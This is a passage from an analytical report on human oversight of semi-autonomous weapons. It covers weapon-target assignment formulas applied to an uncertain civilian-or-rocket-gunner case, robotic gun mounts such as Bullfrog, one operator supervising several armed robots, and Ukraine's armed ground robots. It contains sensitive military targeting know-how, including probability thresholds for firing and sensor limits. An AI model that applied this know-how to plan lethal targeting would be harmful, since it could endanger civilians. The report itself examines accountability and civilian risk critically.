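| Authorise | The operator | Sensor operator, weapon operator and battalion post | Kowal and Rider do not say who gives final approval |

### The assignment problem

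Matching shooters to targets to get the greatest expected effect is a well-known mathematical problem, weapon-target assignment. In its standard form, the task is to choose the assignments that make this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ, with each shooter i taking at most one target

The value vⱼ measures how much it matters to stop target j. The probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that shooter i hits target j and puts it out of action. The decision variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if shooter i is assigned to target j and 0 if not.

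The symbol Π means multiplying over all the shooters. A shooter who fires at the target contributes the chance of a miss, 1 − p, and any other shooter contributes 1. The product is the chance that everyone who fires at the target misses. Multiplying it by v gives the value expected to survive, and Σ adds this up over all the targets.

If a machine gunner has a 0.7 chance of destroying a target worth 10, the expected surviving value is 3. A second weapon with a 0.6 chance reduces this to 10 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 1.2. The second weapon removes only 1.8, but would have removed 6 if it had fired alone. Each extra shooter on the same target adds less, so the formula tends to spread fire across targets. The infantry manual likewise warns against overkill.

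Software is attractive here because the number of possible assignments grows very quickly as shooters and targets are added. Three shooters who can each take one of three targets or hold fire have 64 possible plans. Nine soldiers facing ten targets have more than two billion.

### The man by the shed

The squad at the farm wall can serve as an example, with invented numbers. T1 is the enemy machine gun, worth 10, and T2 is an enemy rifleman, worth 4. T3 is the man by the shed with the long object, who is either a rocket gunner or a civilian. As a target, a rocket gunner is worth 12 and a civilian 0, so T3's expected value is 12q, where q is the probability that he is a rocket gunner. The squad has a rifleman, a machine gunner and a robotic gun available.

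| | T1, machine gun | T2, rifleman | T3, man by the shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 4 | 12q |
| Rifleman's chance of a hit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Machine gunner's chance of a hit | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Robot's chance of a hit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The best plan always sends the machine gunner to T1 and the rifleman to T2. Only the robot's target depends on q. These are the expected surviving values for the two plans that compete:

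| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes T3 | 3 + 1.6 + 2.16 = 6.76 | 3 + 1.6 + 0.72 = 5.32 |
| Robot joins the machine gunner on T1 | 1.2 + 1.6 + 7.2 = 10.0 | 1.2 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 5.2 |

The total is lower at q = 0.6 if the robot is pointed at the man by the shed (T3), and at q = 0.2 if it is used as a second weapon on the enemy machine gun (T1). The robot removes 1.8 from the total when assigned to T1 and 0.7 × 12q, or 8.4q, when assigned to T3. The plan changes where these are equal, at q = 1.8 ÷ 8.4, or about 0.21.

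If the software estimates a 22 per cent chance that he is a rocket gunner and a 78 per cent chance that he is a civilian, it still assigns the robot to him. It has made no error in the calculation, because a small chance of a very dangerous enemy outweighs a modest improvement against an enemy whom another gun already covers.

The squad leader would have difficulty seeing this, because the best plan is the same at every value of q above 0.21. A screen that showed only the plan would display "robot to T3" whether the man was almost certainly a rocket gunner or probably a farmer. It also wouldn't show how close the decision was. At q = 0.2 the two totals differ by about 2 per cent, and a slightly different guess about the robot's accuracy would reverse the result.

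A worse problem appears when the fight is nearly over. The formula allows a shooter to hold fire, but doing so never improves the result, because shooting at any target with a value above zero reduces the sum. If the machine gun and the rifleman are out of action and the software gives the man by the shed a 1 per cent chance of being a rocket gunner, the best plan under the formula assigns all three weapons to him.

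### When doubt bars the target

One fix is to add a penalty for killing a civilian. If the penalty is 12, the same as the value of a rocket gunner, the robot takes T3 only when q exceeds about 0.61. If it is 100, q has to exceed about 0.92. The penalty also gives the squad a reason to hold fire. But somebody has to choose its size, and a valuable enough target can still outweigh it.

"Weapons tight", by contrast, requires positive identification. In the formula, x for T3 stays at zero for every shooter until a person has identified the man, whatever his value. Until then, the robot would join the machine gunner on T1 at q = 0.6, just as it does at q = 0.2.

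This rule also has a drawback, because at q = 0.6 it raises the surviving value from 6.76 to 10.0 and would, more often than not, leave a real rocket gunner free to fire. Someone who thinks only about the squad's safety could reasonably prefer the weighted rule. The case for the bar is that the man by the shed, if he is a farmer, has done nothing to accept the risk of being shot. The law of war also has its own rule about doubt, which is discussed in the section on who answers when the wrong person is shot.

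A ban on targeting people who have not been positively identified still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough. If an army let software count anything above 95 per cent certainty as positive identification, it would again be using a threshold, but at least a fixed one. Under the weighted rule, the certainty needed to aim at a man falls when the enemy he might be is more dangerous or when a gun has no better target, though neither fact is evidence of who he is.

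Public descriptions of Fire Weaver mention keep-out zones and rules of engagement, which sound like prohibitions. Defense Update also uses the phrase "minimizing collateral damage", which sounds like one factor to be weighed against others. The difference could decide what happens to an unidentified man, and the published accounts do not explain how the software treats one.

### Old positions

Assignment software should also help with de-confliction, but only if it has everyone's position right.

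Young (2005), in *Future Integrated Fire Control*, a paper on air and missile defence, explains that one central computer can make all the assignments, but waiting for its decision may take too long. Alternatively, each unit can run the same algorithm on the same data and reach the same answer independently. Each crew can then work out who should shoot without consulting the others, provided that they all share one accurate picture. Sharing that picture is already hard for ships and missile batteries, and it is harder for an infantry squad, which has smaller radios, more obstacles around it and soldiers who often take cover.

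Devices that hold different data can produce different plans. In the illustrative squad, suppose the robot's computer has q at 0.25 while the squad leader's tablet, which missed the last update, has it at 0.15. The tablet shows the robot joining the attack on the machine gun, but the robot is turning towards the man by the shed. If the leader approves the plan on the tablet, he has approved something other than what the robot is about to do.

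Location errors can bring back the double shooting that the software was meant to prevent. Compass errors can misplace marks by several metres, so if two soldiers report the same enemy machine gun, the map may show two. Jette mentioned the need for software that can tell whether several images show one thing or more than one. Without it, the formula counts the gun's value twice. At q = 0.6, the best plan then moves the rifleman from T2, the real enemy rifleman, to the imaginary second gun, leaving nobody to cover T2.

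Old reports of friendly positions are more dangerous. A soldier who runs at three metres a second and last reported his position 20 seconds ago may be 60 metres from his symbol on the map. The software will keep shots away from the place he left and may assign one through the place he has reached. Fire Weaver reduces one source of error by locating things on a shared three-dimensional model instead of relying on satellite navigation, but this only makes a position more accurate at the moment someone reports it. Civilians carry no equipment that reports their positions, so a yard that appears empty on the map may be empty, or nobody may have looked there.

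The human assistant gunner checks the line of fire by eye just before the shot, which requires no network. If a squad drops this check because the software has already cleared the shot, it loses its best protection against an outdated map.

### Who sets the values

A ranking program needs the leaders' priorities as numbers, and it needs them before the fight.

In the CNALT demonstration, the platoon leader supplied them by entering the commander's guidance, which covered target range, types of high-payoff target (those whose loss would most help the platoon's own side), areas of engagement, probability of kill, ammunition use and drone battery life. The target types correspond roughly to v in the formula, and the probability of kill to p. The areas of engagement work more like a rule that excludes targets outside them. So the commander sets the priorities, the platoon leader enters them,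 and the engineers decide how the program turns them into a choice of target. Where recognition software supplies the labels, its developers also influence the result through q.

The people who set these numbers may not realise what they are deciding. In the example, a rocket gunner is worth 12, and the robot aims at the man by the shed once q passes 0.21. If a commander who has lost soldiers to rockets doubles the value to 24, the threshold falls to about 0.11. He meant to register that rocket gunners are dangerous, but he has also decided, without seeing the figure, that a one-in-nine chance is enough to point a gun at somebody.

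Values set in advance also go out of date. When enemy riflemen start moving around the flank, a squad leader changes the order of targets by shouting. With software, somebody has to change the values or override the assignment during the fight, and that person needs the authority and a hand free to do it.

The weights and exact formulas for Fire Weaver, CNALT and the ranking algorithm planned for ATLAS are not public, and these systems may not use a formula like this one at all. There is a sound military reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew the weights could disguise a decoy to rank first. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how much doubt the programs allow.

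If the robot shot the man by the shed and he was a farmer, the squad leader could say that he approved the software's plan, and the platoon leader that he entered the guidance correctly. The commander could say that he only called rocket gunners a priority, and the engineer that the program did what the guidance required. All four statements could be true, and no one of them in particular would be responsible for deciding that a 22 per cent chance was enough, unless the army had made somebody choose that figure and sign for it. The squad leader still pressed the button, but how much he could have known at that moment depends on what the robotic gun showed him and how long it gave him to look.

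## Robotic guns that find a target and wait for approval

A robotic gun mount adds cameras, motors and software to an ordinary machine gun or rifle. The most automated mounts find a target and aim the weapon at it, and then a person, usually watching a screen, decides whether to fire. Manufacturers sell these mounts mainly for shooting down small drones, but they can also be used to shoot people.

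### Bullfrog

On 20 July 2026, Allen Control Systems, a company in Austin, Texas, announced that the US Marine Corps had selected its Bullfrog mount for a counter-drone system called L-MADIS. L-MADIS consists of two small all-terrain vehicles, one for command and one carrying jamming equipment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Bullfrog would shoot at drones that the jamming fails to stop, such as those that fly without a radio link, according to Eric B in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*. TechSpot puts the initial prototype contract at $6.2 million.

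The main attraction of these guns is cost. Iran's Shahed drones cost around $35,000 each, and some of the missiles that American forces fire at them cost around $4 million, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). Bullfrog's maker says the gun can destroy a drone for as little as $10, but that excludes the mount, which sells for around $350,000, according to Reuters reporter Jeans.

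The company says the version for the M240, a 7.62-millimetre machine gun, weighs 300 pounds without ammunition, fires up to 850 rounds a minute and has a maximum effective range of 800 metres. Most reports assume that the Marines will get this version, but the company did not answer when Janes asked which of its four versions it would supply, according to Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*.

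Bullfrog finds its targets with cameras alone, so it gives off no radar signal that an enemy could trace, according to Il Giornale's *Il “cannone robot” dei Marines contro gli sciami di droni*. TechSpot reports that the gun detects, identifies, tracks and acquires a target, then presents it to the operator, who decides whether to approve the shot. Military Times describes footage in which the gun fires, tilts slightly and re-aims with no gunner touching it.

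There is little independent evidence of how well this works. Jeans describes a demonstration on a Texas ranch in 2025, where a Bullfrog on a pickup truck fired about half a dozen rounds and brought a drone down in flames. Later the gun jammed, and the drones flew towards it and away again unharmed. The company says the US Army and Navy have already deployed the mount. Roaten reports in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* that the Army's own large live test, with soldiers of the 1st Cavalry, was not due until October 2026.

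### The dispute over ground targets

The company's announcement mentions only drones and other airborne threats. But TechSpot reported that the company's published footage also shows Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground.

TechSpot relays the company's response, a statement to the technology site The Register. The company said Bullfrog can identify and target people but cannot engage them without human oversight, and that it has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets, including human combatants". It also said it designed the system to comply with the laws of war and accepted rules of engagement.

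The statement does not contradict the footage. According to the statement, the gun cannot decide by itself to shoot a person, but it can do everything up to that point. As TechSpot reports it, the statement does not explain how the protections work or who could switch them off, which matters because a software restriction depends on control over who may change the software.

Published descriptions also disagree about the operator's role. *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* (Mathews, 2025) describes a person pressing a button to fire, which puts the human in the loop. A reference entry by Janes calls the system "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop". Eric B reports an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, with a human authorising every engagement. Janes may be using the term loosely, but an operator in the loop would be answerable for approving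 a shot, whereas one on the loop would be answerable for failing to stop it.

The software identifies targets as well as aiming at them, although the company told Mathews that it automates only the aiming and that humans remain in full control.

### A rifle turret on a small vehicle

A second design gives the operator more to do. The War Zone's *Little Radar-Toting Robotic Gun Vehicle Aims To Protect Squads From Drones* describes a system that three companies offered jointly before a US Army trade show. The Israeli company Smart Shooter supplied the Smash Hopper, a remote-controlled turret that holds an ordinary infantry rifle with a computerised sight. Leonardo DRS supplied a compact radar, and HDT Global supplied the Hunter WOLF, a six-wheeled robotic vehicle that can follow whoever carries its controller.

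The sight's camera and software detect possible targets. Once the sight locks on to one, it calculates the best point of aim. The operator then steers the rifle with a tablet-style controller and fires.

The radar can detect objects up to 30 kilometres away, depending on their size, which is far beyond the range of a rifle. The War Zone could not establish whether the radar was connected to the turret. On a comparable vehicle from the German company Rheinmetall, the radar automatically passes a target to the optical sensors (Fiorenza, 2023). An automatic link saves time, but it also means the radar determines where the operator looks first.

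| Step | Bullfrog, as its maker describes it | Smash Hopper on the Hunter WOLF |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software, from camera images | The radar or the sight's software |
| Identify | Software, with the operator able to disagree | The operator, from the camera picture |
| Rank | Not publicly described | The operator |
| Assign | Only one gun | Only one gun |
| Aim | Software and motors | The operator, towards a point that the sight calculates |
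| Authorise | The operator | The operator or a leader |
| Fire | The gun, after the operator approves | The operator, through the controller |
| Assess | Software corrects the aim; who decides to stop is not publicly described | The operator, through the camera |

An operator who steers the rifle has to keep looking at the target, but Bullfrog's operator can approve a target after a glance.

### What one approval covers

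TechSpot writes that a person authorises each shot. This cannot be literally true of sustained fire, because the gun fires 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second. Each approval must cover at least a burst.

An operator's approval might cover much more than one shot. The gun might fire for as long as the operator holds the button, fire one burst of a fixed length, or keep firing and correcting its aim until the software classifies the target as destroyed. In the first arrangement, the operator can stop the gun by letting go. In the last, the operator presses once and the software then controls both the aim and when to stop firing. Public accounts of Bullfrog do not make clear which arrangement it uses.

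The difference matters little against a drone, because extra rounds fired into the wreckage do little harm. It matters more against people, because a man may drop his weapon after the first burst, or a woman may run out to help him. A six-round burst ends in less than half a second, too quickly for an operator to react. The operator has time to look again between bursts only if the gun waits for a second approval.

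### What the operator can check

The operator mostly sees what the gun's cameras show. If the same cameras found the target, a shadow that misled the software may mislead the operator too. A soldier beside the gun could look over it and see the target directly, but Bullfrog's operator may be inside a vehicle or at a remote console. In 2026 Bullfrog's maker also showed the gun on a driverless buggy that plans its own route, according to Indian Defense News' *Robotic ULTRA UGV With Bullfrog Turret Showcases Future of Counter-Drone Warfare* (2026). There may be nobody near the gun to notice a friendly soldier close to the line of fire.

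Zooming in a camera also shows more detail but less of the scene. Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels across and the man by the shed is 400 metres away. With a 10-degree field of view, the picture covers about 70 metres, and each pixel covers nearly 4 centimetres, which is wider than a hoe handle or a rifle barrel. Zooming in to 2 degrees makes the handle about four pixels wide, which might be enough to tell what he is holding. But the picture now covers only 14 metres, so a child playing 10 metres to his left would be outside it. Real cameras vary, but an operator who sees only the close-up cannot check who else is nearby.

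The time available to approve a shot depends on the target. A drone flying at 30 metres a second crosses the gun's 800-metre range in about 27 seconds. The software uses some of that time to identify the drone, and the operator has to leave enough for a second burst if the first one misses. If trees hide the drone until it is 150 metres away, all of this has to happen in five seconds. A man walking towards the gun from 400 metres away takes more than four minutes to reach it, but if he has a rocket launcher, he can fire from where he is.

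An approval button, like a target list, leaves out the alternatives to firing, so refusing to press it can feel like doing nothing. With L-MADIS, the alternative might be to keep jamming the drone. In the case of the man by the shed, it might be to send up a small drone to look from the other side.

### From drones to people

An army could reasonably adopt a loose rule of shooting at any drone the software marks as hostile unless someone sees a reason to object. The same rule would be far more dangerous against people, even if the software were equally accurate.

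Suppose the software correctly marks 95 per cent of hostile targets and wrongly marks 5 per cent of harmless ones. Over a front line where most friendly drones are on the ground, perhaps 1,600 of every 2,000 drones it detects are hostile. It marks 1,520 of those and 20 of the 400 friendly ones, so nearly 99 per cent of the marks are right. In a village with 100 enemy fighters and 1,900 civilians, it marks 95 fighters and 95 civilians, so half the marks are wrong even though the software's error rates are the same.

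A robotic gun would probably be worse at identifying human targets than drones. Its software can tell a lot about what a drone is from its shape and flight, although these may not show whose side it is on. A civilian and a fighter out of uniform have the same shape. Unlike a drone, a fighter can also surrender and stop being a lawful target, and the software would have to recognise the gesture.

The cost of a mistake also changes. Let q be the probability that a target is hostile, L the harm if a hostile target gets through, and C the harm of shooting a harmless one. Weighing only these harms, firing makes sense when:

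q × L > (1 − q) × C, or q > C ÷ (C + L)

Losing a friendly drone might count as 1 and letting an armed one through as 100, because it may kill a soldier. The gun should then fire whenever q is above about 1 per cent. If the software's marks are 99 per cent reliable, an operator can approve almost without looking and be right to do so. But if the harmless target is a civilian whose life counts as much as the soldier's, C is also 100 and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. In the village, the software's mark only just reaches that threshold, and the requirement for positive identification is stricter still. The decision then depends on what the operator can tell about the target beyond the mark, and an operator who has spent months approving drones has had little practice at this.

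(Shooting at drones is not harmless to people either, since bullets that miss come down somewhere.)

Little in the hardware would limit the guns to shooting at drones. The War Zone expected the rifle turret to be usable against ground targets, and Smart Shooter has released a video of a truck-mounted Smash Hopper being used that way. Bullfrog's makers and a partner have put it on a naval drone to fight "aerial and surface targets", according to UNN's *American engineers integrated the autonomous Bullfrog turret onto the Ukrainian Magura V7*. Jeans mentions a possible role as a fixed sentry at military bases or on the US-Mexico border. Most of what moves near a border is people, though such a sentry might shoot only at drones.

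*Magic Bullets*, a U.S. Army article on artificial intelligence in weapons, calls it "trivial" to build a cheap, fully automated system that detects, tracks and shoots a person. It adds that hobbyists' automated paintball and airsoft turrets have hit more than 70 per cent of moving targets.

The choice of weapon can restrict a turret's use more firmly than software does. In August 2026 the US Army tested a turret that detects drones by sound, tracks them by camera and fires a shotgun at ranges of 10 to 100 metres, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. It could still kill someone close by, but it is poorly suited to shooting people far away. But a drone has to come very close before the turret can stop it.

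### A gunner who can wait

The makers still have a serious case, and part of it applies more to people than to drones. A motorised mount does not tremble or flinch. Janes gives Bullfrog's pointing accuracy as better than one minute of angle, or a sixtieth of a degree, which is about 23 centimetres at 800 metres. The bullets will scatter more widely than that, but a steadier gun should need fewer of them. The US Army expects the same benefit from its own fire control for remote weapon stations, according to its *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*. In a village, firing fewer rounds means that fewer go through the walls of houses.

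The more important advantage is that the operator does not have to be under fire. A rifleman at the farm wall who thinks he sees a rocket launcher has to choose between shooting a man who may be a farmer and risking his own life. An operator in cover, with only the gun exposed, risks only the equipment, so he can wait to see whether the man raises the object to his shoulder or starts digging with it.

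This works only if the gun is alone. If it stands beside the squad, as a gun that protects soldiers from drones normally would, a rocket aimed at the gun threatens them too, and they stay in danger while the operator waits. The army also has to want the operator to wait. A unit that judges its operators by how quickly they approve targets will lose most of the benefit.

A rifleman who shot the farmer could fairly tell an investigator that he feared for his life, but a remote operator usually could not. It would therefore be fair to expect a better explanation from the operator if he had a clear picture and a minute to spare. It would be much harder to blame him if he had a blurred image and three seconds, or if he was watching several other guns at the time.

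## Several armed robots under one operator

An operator with one robotic gun may have a few seconds or several minutes to judge a target. Armies would like one operator to handle several robots, since a squad has few people to spare. The time available for each judgement then depends on what the other robots are doing.

### The Fort Knox trial

On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles searched for targets as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The trial was part of RACER, an off-road driving programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military. An older DARPA project, Squad X, had paired soldiers on foot with robots and drones that gathered information for them, according to a copy of a Verge article, *DARPA's Squad X project pairs Marines and robots*. The Fort Knox vehicles went beyond gathering information and took part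 in a simulated attack.

The US Army published an account a week later, and OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* summarizes it. The trial began with a simulated threat warning based on satellite images. An operator then gave the mission to the four vehicles. Nobody had to steer them, because an operator only marks a grid over passable ground and the vehicles detect the terrain with their own sensors.

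Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a test in which one vehicle went ahead up a track while three others waited behind. Halfway up a hill, the lead vehicle detected a possible target and stopped for orders. It carried a boxed drone that could have flown closer to look or, if armed, to attack. Two more vehicles moved up to cover the first, and a simulated rocket then struck a target on a nearby hill, about 275 metres away. The fourth vehicle then came forward over the ridge to assess the scene.

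A person had to approve the rocket before it fired. That person received each detection as a cropped picture of what the robot had seen. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that movement, detection and tracking were autonomous, "but they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger".

An investigator could not tell from these accounts who or what chose the vehicle that fired. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes robots that can coordinate attacks, which could mean that software assigned the target or only that the vehicles covered one another. The number of people involved is also unclear. One operator assigned the mission, but OKdiario mentions operators who watched all four vehicles from a room. If each vehicle had its own watcher, the trial did not test whether one person can supervise four. The Army published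 no figures for hits, misses or response times.

RACER's results are mainly about driving. In January 2026 DARPA reported on the programme's eighth and final experiment, which tested software that anticipates what lies ahead of a vehicle so that the vehicle can drive faster and more safely. However well that software recognises obstacles, its performance is not evidence that the targeting software can tell a rocket gunner from a farmer.

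According to OKdiario, the US military's European Command, which wanted to send robots out beyond its own front line, requested the trial. Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies. DARPA planned another test in December to get soldiers' opinions, but no results appear to be public. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the US Army also held a live-fire demonstration there in November with drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and missiles.

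### Ten times faster in Kenya

Robots can also speed up an attack without carrying a weapon. In Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya, British troops scouted with two Gereon vehicles, small tracked robots made by ARX Robotics. The robots sent information on targets directly to ASGARD, the British Army's AI-assisted targeting network, according to New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*. Earlier British trials showed that ground robots could direct an HX-2, a drone that loiters in the air and then flies into its target.

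ARX announced on 24 November 2026 that the link had made the cycle from finding a target to striking it ten times faster. The robots themselves did not fire. As Chip.pl points out, the company did not publish how it measured the speedup or the times before and after. It also did not explain which tasks the artificial intelligence had done.

Without those times, outsiders can't tell whether the network saved time on passing messages or on checking targets. Suppose a strike used to take 30 minutes, with 26 for relaying reports, three for identifying the target and approving the attack, and one for the drone's flight. Eliminating the relaying would leave four minutes, making the strike 7.5 times faster. Making it ten times faster would also require cutting a minute from the checking. The true figures may be quite different, and faster messages could even leave more time for checking.

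### One robot and a crew of five

An older experiment provides better evidence about the people, although each crew had only one armed robot. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) reports on a week of gunnery at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. Each of the two five-person crews sat in one Humvee and controlled a second, unmanned Humvee with a gun on it. An engineer drove the crewed vehicle. The other four, who were soldiers in one crew and Marines in the other, served as commander, long-range sensor operator, robot driver and robot gunner.

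The commander and the gunner both identified targets from the camera pictures. The commander authorised the shot and the gunner pulled the trigger, so two people who could see the target had to act before the gun fired. Software that swung the gun towards a reported target had impressed both crews in the simulator, but it was not accurate enough for the real vehicle, so the gunner aimed by remote control.

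| Step | Robotic Wingman, 2018 | Fort Knox, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The crew, through sensors and cameras | The vehicles' software |
| Identify | The commander and the gunner | The operator, from a cropped picture |
| Rank | The commander, with a list of threats on a screen | Not publicly described |
| Assign | Only one armed robot | Not publicly described |
| Aim | The gunner, by remote control | Not publicly described |
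| Authorise | The commander | The operator |
| Fire | The gunner | The vehicle, in simulation, after approval |
| Assess | The commander | Not fully described; the fourth vehicle moved up to observe |

The crews told the researchers that they trusted the robot less after losing the connection to it, and that they felt unsafe with the weapon because it was unreliable. During one live run, the gun jumped on the gunner's screen three times in the middle of a trigger pull, and a shot at too high an angle led to a ceasefire. In another, the gun kept firing after its safety switch was released. If a shot like that killed somebody, an investigator would first have to establish whether the gun had done what the gunner told it to do.

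The crews met the qualifying standard in 44 of 56 engagements without ammunition but in only 11 of 28 with live rounds. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because in the runs without ammunition nobody had to hit anything and the commander judged when the target was down. Half of the live runs also came on the second day, before the crews had practiced much.

Nobody reported being overloaded with information. The crews wanted more of it, and the robot drivers often had too little to do. Supporters of giving one operator several robots could fairly cite both findings, but the people who reported them were each sharing the work of a single robot with three comrades, on a range where each target stayed up for 50 seconds. Real fights may be much shorter. One comment from the crews was that "most firefights are over in 10s".

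Two of the commanders' complaints would become more serious with more robots. Labelling a target as friendly or hostile took several menus and button presses. The list of threats also changed order during an engagement as new targets arrived. A commander who reaches for the second target may touch a different one, and the log would record that he chose it.

The robot's position also affected the shot. In one run, the Marine commander had the driver position the vehicle where the gun could not turn far enough left, and the crew had to try again. At Fort Knox, software controlled the movement. On a vehicle with a fixed or slow-turning weapon, the driving software would help determine which targets the gun can reach and which houses stand behind them. The operator may not think of where the vehicle stops as part of the decision to fire.

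### How many robots one person can handle

Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate the number that one person can manage with a formula called fan-out:

FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can do useful work without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must spend on a robot before leaving it alone again. While one robot works by itself, the operator has time to deal with NT ÷ IT others, so one operator can handle NT ÷ IT + 1 robots in total.

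Suppose a robot can drive and search for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, is then 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. Four robots at 20 seconds each take up the whole 80-second cycle, leaving the operator no time to listen to the radio or think about anything else.

Once the robots meet the enemy, each one needs a new decision after 10 seconds. Fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 20 + 1, or 1.5. The operator still has four robots but can properly look after only one.

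Better driving software barely changes the second figure. It lets robots travel for longer without help, which raises neglect time on the way to a fight. Once they have found somebody, they stop because a person has to decide whether to shoot. An army that based the number of robots per operator on how well they drive would assign too many.

The published figures on interaction time mostly describe calmer moments than a decision to fire. Defense and Munitions relays an account from Overland AI, which made the vehicles in the Fort Knox photographs, of an exercise in which soldiers operating its vehicles took less than three minutes to plan two simultaneous missions with more than 20 checkpoints and five tasks per vehicle. This measures how fast people can assign work to robots, which is a different task from judging whether a man is a lawful target.

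An army could reduce interaction time by simplifying what the operator sees. The cropped pictures at Fort Knox probably do this, because people can take in a small picture quickly. But an operator who asks for the wider view, to check who else is nearby, spends longer on each decision and can manage fewer robots.

### When the requests arrive together

The formula also assumes that robots need the operator's attention one at a time. That might be nearly true of four robots searching separate valleys, but it won't be if they are near the same village, because they may all detect the same group of armed men at once.

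If all four robots send a picture at the same moment and each picture takes 20 seconds to check, the operator reaches the last one after a minute and finishes after 80 seconds. If he tries to answer all four during a 10-second fight, he has 2.5 seconds for each.

If four robots each send the operator a picture of the same man by a shed, the operator may not realise that it is one person. Even if the operator does, four detections may seem like strong confirmation that the man is armed. But the robots run copies of the same software, which can all mistake the same hoe for a rocket launcher.

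So the person who must approve every shot may have the least time to think when the most people are in danger. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on people who work with drone swarms, Longo (2026) warns that operators can remain formally responsible while losing the practical conditions they need to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Longo writes mainly about disaster response, where a hurried operator may send help to the wrong place, but a hurried operator of armed robots may kill the wrong person. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would make a 2.5-second look even less reliable.

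### Can the robots simply wait?

A defender of these systems can reply that a queue of unanswered requests is harmless because a robot does not shoot without approval. The lead vehicle at Fort Knox, for example, stopped on the hill and waited for orders.

This is a good reply if the robots are far ahead of their own troops, because a commander who accepts the loss of some targets and robots can insist on a careful check even when all four requests arrive together.

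As with a single gun, waiting is harder when the robots protect soldiers, and a queue makes the wait longer. If one of the four robots covers the squad at the farm wall and its request is last in the queue, the squad spends a minute under fire before the operator looks at it. The operator will feel pressure to approve requests faster, and the squad leader will probably be shouting at him to do so. He could deal with the robot beside the squad first, but to know which request is urgent, he would have to rely on a ranking made by a person or a program.

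Waiting also makes the picture out of date. A man who walks at 1.5 metres a second covers 90 metres in a minute. He may have dropped his rifle, or the tracking software may have switched to someone else. An operator who approves the old picture is approving a shot at whoever the robot is now following. The operator needs a live view, which takes longer to study, and an approval that expires quickly if the robot does not fire.

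Holding fire also does not deal with a robot that already has approval. While the operator studies the third robot's picture, the first may be firing on a decision he made 30 seconds earlier. If a woman runs into the first robot's line of fire to help a wounded man, the operator won't see her. He can approve four robots in turn, but he cannot watch them all at once in case one has to stop. An army could allow only one robot to fire at a time, but it would lose much of the firepower it wanted from having four.

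Finally, a robot that must wait for approval cannot fire when its radio link fails. The Wingman crews lost contact with their robot several times on a quiet range, where the link reached about a kilometre. An enemy could cut the link deliberately with a jammer. Holding fire is still safer for any civilians nearby, but a commander who keeps losing robots this way will be tempted to let them fire without approval.

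Whether an operator can realistically wait before firing depends largely on choices others make before any target appears. A commander who gives one operator four robots and places them beside a squad makes it likely that the operator will look at some people for only two or three seconds before a gun fires at them. If a farmer dies after such a look, it would be unfair to question only the operator.

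## Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has moved beyond trials and now sends robots armed with machine guns and grenade launchers against Russian soldiers. The operators may be tens of kilometres away, controlling the robots over a radio or satellite link that the Russians are trying to jam.

### Mostly deliveries

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 111,377 ground robot missions from January to August 2026, including 7,511 in January and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The October figure was 31,398, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*.

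Most of these robots carried ammunition, food and water to the front or brought wounded soldiers back. UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet with little reason to play down the fighting robots, reports only "dozens" of assaults. Even 100 assaults would be less than 0.1% of the missions in those eight months. The totals may exclude armed missions, since UA.News describes them as supply and evacuation missions only.

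The armed missions attract more attention. On 14 April 2026, President Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines for the first time in the war, according to a Defense News report relayed by the website News Anyway. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) called this a milestone but predicted that ground robots would matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reported in November that Russian drones had defeated a later Ukrainian attack by 28 armed robots without any soldiers.

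### Choosing a person or a place

The Droid TW, from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, is a small tracked vehicle with a gun turret. The defence ministry approved a version with a 12.7-millimetre Browning heavy machine gun after combat trials, and an operator controls it from a tablet, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s armed forces can now use Droid TW robotic machine gun systems* (2024). DevDroid's head of research told Business Insider that perhaps 90 per cent of the army's Droid TWs carry Brownings, News Anyway reports. The gun can reach targets a kilometre away, and the vehicle moves at up to 7 kilometres an hour. A lighter version carries a 7.62-millimetre machine gun.

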